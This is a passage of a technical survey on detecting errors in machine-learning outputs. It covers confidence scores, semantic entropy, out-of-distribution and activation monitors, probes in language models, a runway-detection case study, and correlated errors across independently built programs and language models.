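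Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), reports a comparison of four scores on three image networks trained on CIFAR-100. Two of the scores were the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the MSP after temperature scaling. The other two came from self-adaptive training, which revises the labels of uncertain examples during training, and from an ensemble of five networks with different starting weights. The gap here is an average over all acceptance rates, so a gap of 0.033 means that accuracy was on average 3.3 percentage points below the ideal.

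| Network | Measure | MSP | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Gap | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| | ECE | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Gap | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | ECE | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Gap | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | ECE | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

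The difference between calibration and ordering is clearest in the small network. Temperature scaling removed almost all of its calibration error but barely changed the gap. The ensemble was slightly less well calibrated than the rescaled network, but its gap was about a quarter smaller.

An earlier paper, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), shows why temperature scaling became popular. It sorted outputs by confidence into 15 bins and found the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin. Temperature scaling reduced this gap from 35.5 to 4.7 percentage points for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, but only from 21.5 to 19.4 for another network, DenseNet 40. A developer who needs trustworthy probabilities should therefore compare confidence with accuracy again after rescaling.

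Part of the ensemble's advantage may come from higher accuracy rather than better ordering. Averaging several networks usually makes predictions more accurate, and a more accurate model tends to have a smaller gap even if its score sorts the outputs no better. Rabanser and Papernot note a similar difficulty with training methods that change both accuracy and ordering. An ensemble also can't expose an error that all its members make with high confidence. In the ImageNet experiment of D'Amour and colleagues, at least two thirds of a network's errors also occurred in a copy with a different random seed.

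To check whether a confidence score can be improved, a developer can train a small network to predict the model's errors from its internal features. On CIFAR-10, such a network predicted errors only slightly better than the maximum softmax probability (MSP), so ranking predictions by MSP was already close to the best available ranking. On CIFAR-100, the network predicted errors noticeably better than the MSP did.

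### The gap in language models

Rabanser and Papernot also ran a preliminary test on multiple-choice questions with Gemma 3, a family of open language models from Google. They used the probability of the first answer token as the score. The average gap was smaller for the 12-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one, which they attribute to the larger model's greater capacity.

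To see whether the larger model's confidence also sorts its answers better, we can compare each model's average gap with that of a random order, given in the last column of the table. A random order has an accuracy of a at every acceptance rate, and its average gap is −a · ln a.

| Questions | Parameters | Accuracy | Average gap | Average gap of a random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 |
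| | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 |
| | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 |

In all four cases, the gap is 35% to 37% of the gap a random order would give. The larger model has a smaller gap because it makes fewer errors, and its confidence is no better for picking out the errors that remain. Two model sizes are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer should not assume that a larger model's confidence score is better for catching errors.

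The gap also depended strongly on the questions. For the smaller model, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of MMLU and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter, which Rabanser and Papernot selected by how far people and language models agreed. A random order has an average gap of at most 1/e ≈ 0.368 at any accuracy, so on the noisiest questions the score was at best slightly more useful than chance. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this to label noise, but disagreement can also mean that a question is difficult, in which case some of these errors would be avoidable.

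### Semantic entropy

Outside multiple-choice tests, a language model can express the same answer in many ways, which makes token probabilities harder to interpret. A low probability for the first token may only mean that the model could have started the sentence differently. The first token may also be a filler word such as "The", so Simhi and colleagues skipped a list of such tokens to measure the probability of the answer itself.

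Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of the answer varies. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024. The monitor asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and groups the answers that mean the same thing. If p_i is the share of probability in group i, the semantic entropy is

−Σ_i p_i ln p_i

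The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and grows as they spread over more groups with different meanings. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, so each date had a share of one third. The entropy was therefore ln 3 ≈ 1.10, the highest possible value for three answers. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5, for example, would have withheld the answer.

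The method catches errors when the model has no stable answer, as with a birthday it never learned, but misses them when the model repeats the same wrong answer. In the Harry Potter example, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave its wrong answer a probability of 0.99. Ten independent samples would all begin with that answer about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), and the entropy would then be zero. More samples would only confirm that the model is consistent.

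Filtering by the score also withholds some good answers. If a user asks for the name of any French city, ten different replies can all be right, but their entropy is high.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model can be confidently wrong because it learned something false or never learned the fact. Simhi and colleagues excluded such cases and looked for confident errors on questions the model can answer. To identify these questions, they gave the model three solved examples followed by the question. They recorded its most likely answer and five more, sampled with some randomness. If all six matched the answer key exactly, they counted the question as one the model can answer.

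They then asked the same question after one of two introductions. The first is the schoolchild's request for help from the Harry Potter example. The second describes two students taking a difficult test. Alice, the smarter one, asks the questions, and Bob tries his best to answer. Bob needs only half the points to pass, and the text, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, advises guessing rather than leaving a question blank. If the model now answered wrongly, Simhi and colleagues counted this as a hallucination despite knowledge. They removed 10% to 45% of these cases as doubtful because the model might have given the correct answer in different words.

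The study scored each remaining error in three ways: by the probability of the first answer token, by the difference between that probability and the runner-up's, and by a version of semantic entropy that gives every group of answers equal weight. Across the three scores, 10% to 40% of these errors were above the best threshold, as mentioned earlier.

This result is conservative in one respect. Simhi and colleagues chose the threshold using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, although right answers were far more common. With the natural proportions, the best threshold was lower and more wrong answers passed. A developer who tunes a threshold on ordinary data would be working with the natural proportions.

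The two introductions led to confident errors on the same questions more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap between the two sets of confident errors as the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. With the first-token probability as the score, the overlap was 18% to 36%, compared with 3% to 13% for random sets of hallucinations of the same size. If two sets are equally large, an overlap of 36% means that about half of the errors in each also occur in the other. With semantic entropy, the overlap was 7% to 27%, again higher than for random sets.

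Some errors should recur when the introduction changes, because a different introduction is less likely to change an answer with a probability of 0.95 than one with a probability of 0.3. The more important point for a monitor is that asking again in another way often produces the same error.

A stronger objection to the prompts is that the model may be confident about what Bob would say, not about the fact itself. A language model continues a text in a plausible way, and a plausible Bob gets some answers wrong. This is less of a problem for the child's request, which Simhi and colleagues wrote as another student setting, without the spelling mistakes. They settled on their prompts before the experiments.

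### Everyday prompts and instruction tuning

Simhi and colleagues addressed this objection in *HACK*, their October 2025 follow-up, with 56 prompts that resemble ordinary use. Some were requests for help, and others told the model to be a knowledgeable assistant and stick to verifiable facts. Human annotators rated the prompts as neutral. In tests with ten of them, three models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 11% of the questions they had previously answered correctly six times out of six.

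Instructions to be truthful did not prevent these errors. Llama-3.1-8B had learned that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, but it answered "Arctic fox" when instructed to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

The follow-up also tested whether the models had the knowledge. The researchers added a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to push it towards factual answers, which can only help if the model already stores the right answer. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions that the model had answered correctly before, but only 5% to 7% on questions that it had always failed. The difference supports the researchers' classification, although most errors of both kinds remained.

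With the everyday prompts, 9% to 43% of hallucinations despite knowledge had confidence above the best threshold, as mentioned earlier. The table shows this percentage on two sets of factual questions for the base version of Mistral-7B and for an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests.

| Score | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, tuned | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, tuned |
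|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6% | 22.4% | 39.6% | 28.7% |
| Difference from the runner-up | 18.1% | 21.8% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 22.8% | 20.0% | 31.2% |

Semantic entropy missed far fewer of these errors than the two probability scores did on the base version, but it had no such advantage on the tuned version. A likely reason is that instruction tuning makes the sampled answers more alike, including the wrong ones.

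Simhi and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models less well calibrated. In both studies, about 20% of the base version's hallucinations had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned version's had at least 0.9. A developer who kept the old threshold after tuning would accept many more errors. But part of this change is only in the scale of the probabilities. The table uses a new threshold for each version, and the share of errors above it rose by about five percentage points on TriviaQA after tuning and fell by about eleven on Natural Questions. Developers should therefore reset the threshold after every round of further training before deciding that the score has become less useful.

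These percentages are shares of a small group of errors, so they can make the problem look more common than it was. The base version of Mistral-7B failed about 5% of the TriviaQA questions it knew, and 17.6% of those errors were above the threshold for first-token probability. That is roughly 1% of the known questions. On Natural Questions, the same calculation gives 3% to 4%. These figures exclude confident errors caused by missing or false knowledge.

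Raising the threshold would catch more errors, but many right answers also had low scores. Simhi and colleagues tested monitors that withhold an answer when repeated samples vary too much. These monitors did well on hallucinations in general but much worse on confident ones, partly by definition, because the researchers selected those errors for their high scores. Detectors that read the model's internal activations, which the next section discusses, missed fewer of the confident hallucinations.

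Both studies used small models from 2024, so the percentages do not carry over to the much larger models of 2026. Repeated attempts give limited evidence about one newer model, GPT-5.6-Sol, which failed 8.6% of Ansari and colleagues' corrected physics questions in all four attempts. Semantic entropy would miss an error if the model gave the same wrong answer each time, but if the four wrong answers differed, the score would be high and the monitor could withhold them. A developer can measure how often a model's wrong answers agree by asking each failed question ten times, even if the model is available only through a company's interface.

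## Monitoring inputs and internal activations

A confidence score uses only the model's output. A runtime monitor can also examine the input, or the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output. Many such monitors are out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, and even a perfect one accepts every in-distribution input, including those the model gets wrong. If every input during use comes from the training distribution, its monitor recall is zero.

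### How the mix of inputs determines recall

Guérin and colleagues measured how many errors a perfect OOD detector catches when some inputs do come from outside the distribution. They used the test images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) as in-distribution data and combined each with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained images of classes unknown to the network, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three contained images altered by an attack program. They tested two network architectures on each of the 27 resulting data sets. Since they knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a perfect detector's decisions.

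For novel classes, the median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half of these 18 experiments the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors. It missed even more when the OOD images were altered versions of known classes. These figures depend on the mix of inputs. If a share q of the inputs is OOD, and the model's error rates are e_out on those inputs and e_in on the rest, the detector's recall is

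q · e_out / (q · e_out + (1 − q) · e_in)

The model is always wrong on novel classes, so e_out = 1. The network's error rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 6.3%. The table shows the effect of adding different numbers of novel images to 10,000 ordinary ones.

| Novel images added | Errors caught | Errors missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 630 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 630 | 61% |
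| 100 | 100 | 630 | 14% |
| 0 | 0 | 630 | 0% |

The detector misses the same 630 errors every time. A developer whose system rarely receives novel images can therefore learn little about it from high recall on a benchmark where half the images are novel.

A perfect OOD detector also rejects inputs that the network would classify correctly. At the brightness setting in these experiments, the network still classified 55.2% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, so more than half of the detector's rejections would be unnecessary.

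Guérin and colleagues then ranked six real monitors by how well they detected OOD images and again by how well they detected errors, and the rankings differed. For example, a monitor called Outside-the-Box had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images. A developer therefore can't choose an error monitor from an OOD benchmark. However, the error tests also mixed in-distribution and OOD images, so they don't show which monitor works best on in-distribution data alone. The researchers also set most thresholds using the right answers, which a developer wouldn't have after deployment.

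Monitor rankings change even between kinds of OOD input. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 monitors on a network for handwritten digits. It measured each monitor's AUROC, here the chance that the monitor rates a random OOD image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Random guessing gives 50%. GradNorm had the highest AUROC on noisy images, at 89%, but 0% on images with inverted colours, which means it rated practically every inverted digit as less suspicious than the ordinary ones.

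### Fitting a monitor only to correct examples

Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training data, as examples of what it should accept. Guérin and colleagues recommend leaving out the examples that the trained model misclassifies. This can help a monitor such as Outside-the-Box, which records the range of every internal feature among the training images of each class and later rejects an input whose features fall outside the ranges. Suppose a feature lies between 0.2 and 0.5 for every frog that the network recognises, but is 0.9 for one frog that it mistakes for a ship. Including that frog in the monitor's training data extends the range to 0.9, so the monitor accepts more errors.

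Across the 54 combinations of data set and network, leaving out the misclassified examples raised average recall from 0.75 to 0.77. Average precision (the share of rejected outputs that were wrong) stayed at 0.68, although a statistical test detected a slight decline. The gain in recall is small but consistent, and it takes almost no extra work.

### What activations add to the confidence score

Monitors that read activations can in principle detect errors on ordinary inputs, but few are designed to do so. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) lists 16 monitoring methods and the events each one detects. Only one entry names in-distribution errors, and two others cover wrong classifications or missed objects in general. The rest concern out-of-distribution inputs, attacks or corrupted data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine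 Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) treats in-distribution errors as a separate threat and recommends testing a monitor against every threat that a safety analysis identifies.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) examines what the feature vector, the activations just before the output layer, adds to the maximum softmax probability (MSP). For example, in a network with two features, x₁ and x₂, and two classes with raw scores x₁ and −x₁, photographs with the features (3, 0) and (3, 8) both get an MSP of 0.998. If x₂ is close to zero for every correctly classified training photograph, the second photograph is unusual, but its MSP does not show this because the scores do not depend on x₂.

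In a real network, the MSP can depend on every feature. But for a very small change to a given feature vector, movement along one direction changes the MSP noticeably, while movement at right angles to it has almost no effect. ViT-B/16, an image transformer with 768 features, so has 767 independent directions at any one point that barely affect the MSP. The direction that does affect it varies from input to input, so the features with little effect can differ too. The same argument applies to any other smooth single-number score, including the one that Shin and Kim propose. The features therefore contain more information than the MSP, but only an experiment can show whether the extra information helps to find errors.

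Shin and Kim tested different ways to measure how unusual a feature vector is. On ViT-B/16, comparing an image only with training images of its predicted class, instead of with all training images, raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. (Here the AUROC is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one.) When they combined the distance with the maximum softmax probability (MSP), this gain shrank to about 0.2 points.

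Their explanation is that training pushes the classes apart in feature space, and the output layer uses the directions that separate them. An image far from the other members of its predicted class along those directions tends to have a low MSP already, so the distance mostly flags the same images. Distances designed for OOD detection also do poorly by themselves. On distorted or unusual images, the MSP of ViT-B/16 had an average AUROC of 85.4%, compared with 49.4% for the distance to nearby training images and 42.3% for a common version of the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlated features.

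### Computing a residual distance

Shin and Kim's own monitor, CANARY, measures how unusual an image is in the remaining directions. It does not require retraining the network.

1. Collect the feature vectors of all training images that the network classifies correctly. Find their mean and the 512 directions along which they vary most.
2. Subtract the mean from a new image's feature vector and remove its components along those 512 directions. For ViT-B/16, this leaves a residual with 256 dimensions.
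3. Measure the distance d from this residual to its 100th-nearest neighbour among the residuals of the correctly classified training images in the predicted class.
4. Convert d to a number between 0 and 1. Let s_r be the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance, so that a low s_r means an unusual image. Let s_m be the share of those images whose MSP is no higher than the new image's.
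5. Combine the two numbers as S = w · ln s_m + (1 − w) · ln s_r, and withhold the output if S is below a threshold.

The weight w comes from labelled validation images and determines how much the residual can change the decision. Suppose an image has an unremarkable confidence (s_m = 0.60) but a very unusual residual (s_r = 0.02). For ViT-B/16, where w = 0.95, the combined score is the same as if the residual were average (s_r = 0.50) and s_m were 0.51 instead of 0.60. For EfficientNet-B4, a weaker network where w = 0.70, it is the same as if the residual were average and s_m were 0.15.

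Shin and Kim tested the score on 77 sets of shifted images for each network. Some sets contained ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise or fog. Others contained drawings and other renditions of the same objects, or photographs selected because they are difficult for classifiers. The table gives the AUROC for three networks.

| Network | MSP, ordinary images | Weight w | MSP, shifted images | CANARY, shifted images |
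|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 87.8% | 0.95 | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.1% | 0.80 | 85.3% | 85.8% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 84.8% | 0.70 | 83.2% | 84.1% |

The gains are smallest where the MSP is already good. For ViT-B/16, the unrounded gain is 0.08 percentage points, which means that CANARY correctly orders only about eight more of every 10,000 random pairs of one right and one wrong answer. For EfficientNet-B4, it correctly orders 88 more. A second version of ViT-B/16, with different fine-tuning and a worse MSP on ordinary images, gained 0.42 points, so the quality of the MSP affects the gain separately from the architecture.

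CANARY also rarely did worse than the MSP. By Shin and Kim's main measure, it fell short in only 3 of 385 tests on five networks, each time by a tiny amount. However, removing the 512 main directions may not be essential. On Swin-B, another network, skipping this step changed the combined AUROC by less than 0.1 points.

### Results on unshifted images

The gains in the table all come from shifted images, so they do not show that CANARY catches errors on ordinary images. Shin and Kim chose w using ordinary photographs, and the value of 0.95 for the stronger networks suggests that the residual adds little on such images. They also acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect a confident error if the image looks typical of the wrong class. They describe this as a limit for shifted images, but it applies equally to an ordinary photograph of a frog whose features resemble those of a ship.

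*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) tests a monitor on unshifted images. The monitor reads activations at five depths of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and computes how much coarse and fine variation they contain at each depth, along with simple statistics such as their mean and variance. A small recurrent network then predicts whether the classification is wrong.

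With three random seeds, the monitor reached AUROCs of 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%. The average of 79.0% is far above the 50.5% reported for the MSP, but the comparison is unconvincing. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 93% for the MSP on CIFAR-10 in 2016, so a score near chance suggests a fault in the baseline or an unusual test. The monitor was also trained partly on errors from the validation set and tested on errors from the same set. The paper describes no separation between them, so the monitor may have memorised some of the test cases.

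Other results in the paper also cast doubt on its explanation that errors cause larger changes in the spectrum from one layer to the next. The average change was only 1.9% larger for wrong answers than for right ones. If both groups follow roughly normal distributions, this measure alone would score a wrong answer higher than a right one only about 54% of the time. Removing the spectral component raised the monitor's AUROC from 90.9% to 95.8% in the one run that tested this, although the two versions trained for different lengths of time.

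Rabanser and Papernot's error-predicting network, described in the previous section, provides better evidence about unshifted data. It was noticeably better than the MSP on CIFAR-100 but only slightly better on CIFAR-10. Whether activations help therefore depends on the task and the model, and a developer has to measure the benefit on labelled in-distribution examples that were not used to fit the monitor.

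### Probes in language models

For language models, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations and predicts whether an answer is wrong. A linear probe takes the activation vector h at one layer and one token, and computes

probability of error = σ(w · h + b)

where σ, as in earlier formulas, turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts only the vector w and the number b, using answers that someone has marked right or wrong. The language model itself doesn't change. A developer needs access to its activations, however, which companies usually do not provide through their interfaces.

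A probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly before the model writes anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read the activations at the end of the question in open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on general trivia questions also predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions. They did better than the models' own statements of confidence and than methods without access to the activations. A system could use such a probe to send a question to a person or a search tool without first generating an answer.

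Other probes use activations from the model's answer. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) got its best results from activations at the exact words that contain the answer, such as a name in a longer sentence. Its probes improved error detection but did not transfer from one kind of task to another. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) cites a similar finding from earlier work, in which probes transferred between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but failed on tasks that required other skills.

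Transfer also varies between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained correctness probes on each of three question sets and tested them on the other two. It compared their accuracy with a baseline that always gives the more common verdict ("right" or "wrong"). For a Llama model, probes beat this baseline by an average of 18.9 percentage points on their own question set and 15.2 points on the others. For a Gemma and a Qwen model, the transferred probes did worse than the baseline on average.

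Training probes on more varied data may help them transfer to new data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes trained on a single data set lost about 25% of their accuracy on other data, while probes trained on more than 40 varied data sets transferred well. It proposes that a model has both general directions for truth and directions specific to one subject, which would explain why some studies find good transfer and others almost none. Difficulty may matter too. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) varied difficulty within a single subject and concluded that such probes are more fragile than earlier studies assumed.

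Even on data like its training data, a probe can appear to work while measuring something other than its target. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the model followed instructions that prescribed its answer. In the probe's training data, the truth and the prescribed answer determined each other exactly, so no test on similar data could show which one the probe had learned. Adding labelled examples that broke this correspondence solved the problem. A probe trained on the mixed data recovered the truth with an AUROC of 100% in the main experiment, though it also had more training examples.

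The same problem could affect probes for in-distribution errors. If a model errs mostly on obscure topics, a probe may learn to recognise obscure topics instead of errors. It would score well on ordinary test data but miss a confident error about a familiar subject, such as the publisher of a Harry Potter book. Developers can check for this by testing the probe separately on errors about familiar topics and correct answers about obscure ones. The comparison by Simhi and colleagues is encouraging because detectors that read activations missed fewer confident errors than monitors based on repeated answers.

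### Three monitors for an aircraft landing system

Some systems combine several monitors. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested this on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network learned from 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The clean test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. Dario and colleagues counted an error when the network missed the runway, marked something else as a runway or drew its box too inaccurately, and found errors on 20.2% of the clean images.

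Before the network runs, one monitor checks the operating conditions by comparing the aircraft's position and angles with the ranges for a normal approach, such as a roll of at most 10 degrees to either side. Another monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its pixel values are) and number of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. After the network runs, a third monitor compares its activations with those from correct detections in training. This monitor works much like Outside-the-Box and follows Guérin and colleagues' advice to leave out incorrect examples.

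Dario and colleagues used three measures, each a share of all n test images:

- safety gain = (wrong outputs that the monitor rejects) / n
- residual hazard = (wrong outputs that the monitor accepts) / n
- availability cost = (right outputs that the monitor rejects) / n

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the network's error rate. The table's last column gives the error rate among accepted images, which can be calculated from the other three columns.

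| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Activations | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Conditions and statistics | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| Conditions and activations | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
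| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected almost half of the errors. Their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement one another. But the monitors also needlessly rejected 31.1% of all images, and the error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

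The image statistics monitor was little better than random rejection. It rejected 19.1% of the images and had a safety gain of 0.041, while rejecting the same number at random would have given 0.191 × 0.202 ≈ 0.039. The operating conditions monitor was also only slightly better than random. The activation monitor rejected 10.6% of the images and had a safety gain of 0.040, about twice the 0.021 expected from random rejection.

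The images that passed both input checks are the closest the study comes to purely in-distribution data, although four simple image properties cannot establish that an image is in-distribution. The network was wrong on 19.5% of these images, nearly as often as on the whole test set. The activation monitor caught only about 17% of these errors. The network was wrong on about 38% of the additional images the monitor rejected, about twice the rate expected from rejecting images at random.

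In another test, Dario and colleagues corrupted the test images with fog, blur, noise or excess brightness, each at three strengths. The operating conditions monitor cannot detect these corruptions because they don't change the aircraft's position or angles. The table gives some results for the other two monitors, with safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost in that order.

| Corruption | Network's error rate | Image statistics | Activations |
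|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 0.089 / 0.153 / 0.311 | 0.050 / 0.192 / 0.076 |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 0.281 / 0.012 / 0.666 | 0.080 / 0.213 / 0.090 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 0.060 / 0.327 / 0.134 | 0.062 / 0.326 / 0.108 |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 0.816 / 0 / 0.184 | 0.047 / 0.769 / 0.085 |

Under heavy noise, the image statistics monitor left no residual hazard because it rejected every image. This may be the right response when the network fails on four images out of five. But in heavy fog, it rejected about 95% of images, although the network was right on 71% of them. On images with medium frosted blur, both monitors did slightly worse than random rejection. The activation monitor caught few errors under heavy noise, perhaps because the noise also disturbs the activations it relies on.

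Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first, then using the activation monitor for the finer decisions. They conclude that all three monitors still reject too many correct outputs to be used in a safety-critical system.

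## Checking with second models and outside evidence

The three monitors in the aircraft landing system together still accepted about half of the network's errors. Developers can also compare an output with something the model did not produce, such as another model's answer, a test run or a later outcome. A second model exposes an error only if it gives a different answer, so its usefulness depends on whether both models fail on the same inputs.

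### The arithmetic of shared failures

The probability that two models both fail on an input is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first fails)

Suppose two models each fail on 1% of inputs. If their failures are independent, the second model fails on 1% of the inputs where the first one fails, so both fail on one input in 10,000. If the second model shares half of the first one's failures, both fail on one input in 200. Over 10,000 inputs, the first model makes 100 errors, and the second can expose only 50 of them, compared with 99 if their failures were independent.

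Models can share failures even if they have no training data in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 2% of a set of yes-or-no questions are hard. Each model gets all the easy questions right and a random half of the hard ones wrong, independently of the other models. Each model then has an error rate of 1%, but two models fail together on 2% × ½ × ½ = 0.5% of the questions.

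| Wrong answers to 10,000 questions | Independent failures | Failures only on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 100 | 100 |
| Two models together | 1 | 50 |
| Majority of three models | 3 | 100 |
| All three models together | 0.01 | 25 |

In the last column, a majority vote is no better than a single model. A monitor that withholds an answer unless all three models agree still helps, because it lets through only 25 of the 100 errors and withholds just 75 right answers.

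### Independently written programs

Software engineers tackled this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from the same specification and the system uses the majority output. With three versions, the output is still correct if one program is faulty and the other two are right. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with multiple versions again because language models have made code cheap to produce. The idea comes from hardware, where spare parts help because parts wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that redundancy does not automatically bring the same benefit to software, which fails because of design faults.

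In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, each working separately, wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

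Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed, and the other four were right on more than 99%. Yet eight programs failed together on some inputs. If the failures had been independent, even at the highest rates these figures allow, the chance of any such case in a million tests would have been below one in ten billion. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

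The experiment covered a single problem, and most of the students had only a few months of work experience. Jack Ganssle, editor of The Embedded Muse, quotes the study's conclusion, which rejects independence at the 99% confidence level but only for that problem. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that critics made inaccurate statements about the work.

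Knight and Leveson also object to a common shortcut in testing, which is to run two versions on many inputs and assume the output is right whenever they agree. Two earlier experiments had done this, so they could not have detected an error common to both versions. Disagreement is more informative than agreement, provided the system has a safe way to respond to it. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when two programs gave different results.

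### Language models that share errors

Different language models often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. For 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

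A monitor that compares two models' answers misses the joint failures where both give the same wrong answer, and the agreement rate is the share of joint failures where this happens. If two models both fail on 50 of 10,000 questions and agree on 60% of those, the monitor misses 30 of them. Faults in the answer key can inflate this rate, because two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error when the key is wrong. Accurate models would be miscounted this way more often, so faults in the key may explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement.

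Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure the overlap with a score called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). Let c_obs be the probability that two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities they give to the right option. For questions with m options, independent models would agree with probability

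c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)/(m − 1)

and the score is

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and always put all their probability on one option. Both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10, choosing the same wrong option on 6 of those. Then c_obs = 0.76, c_exp = 0.64 + 0.04/3 ≈ 0.653, and CAPA is about 0.31. An older measure, error consistency, counts two different wrong answers as agreement, although a monitor could catch such a case.

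Goel and colleagues found that, by this score, the mistakes of popular language models become more similar as the models become more capable. They also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, even after the researchers corrected for those models' accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

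*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 test of 15 models, including newer ones, on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that failed the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 models scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905.

The 87% is hard to interpret without knowing how high it would be by chance. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, then every question that only one model failed counts as 100%. The vote result is stronger evidence. The 15 models averaged 74.6% accuracy, and if they had failed independently, the majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions instead of 84%.

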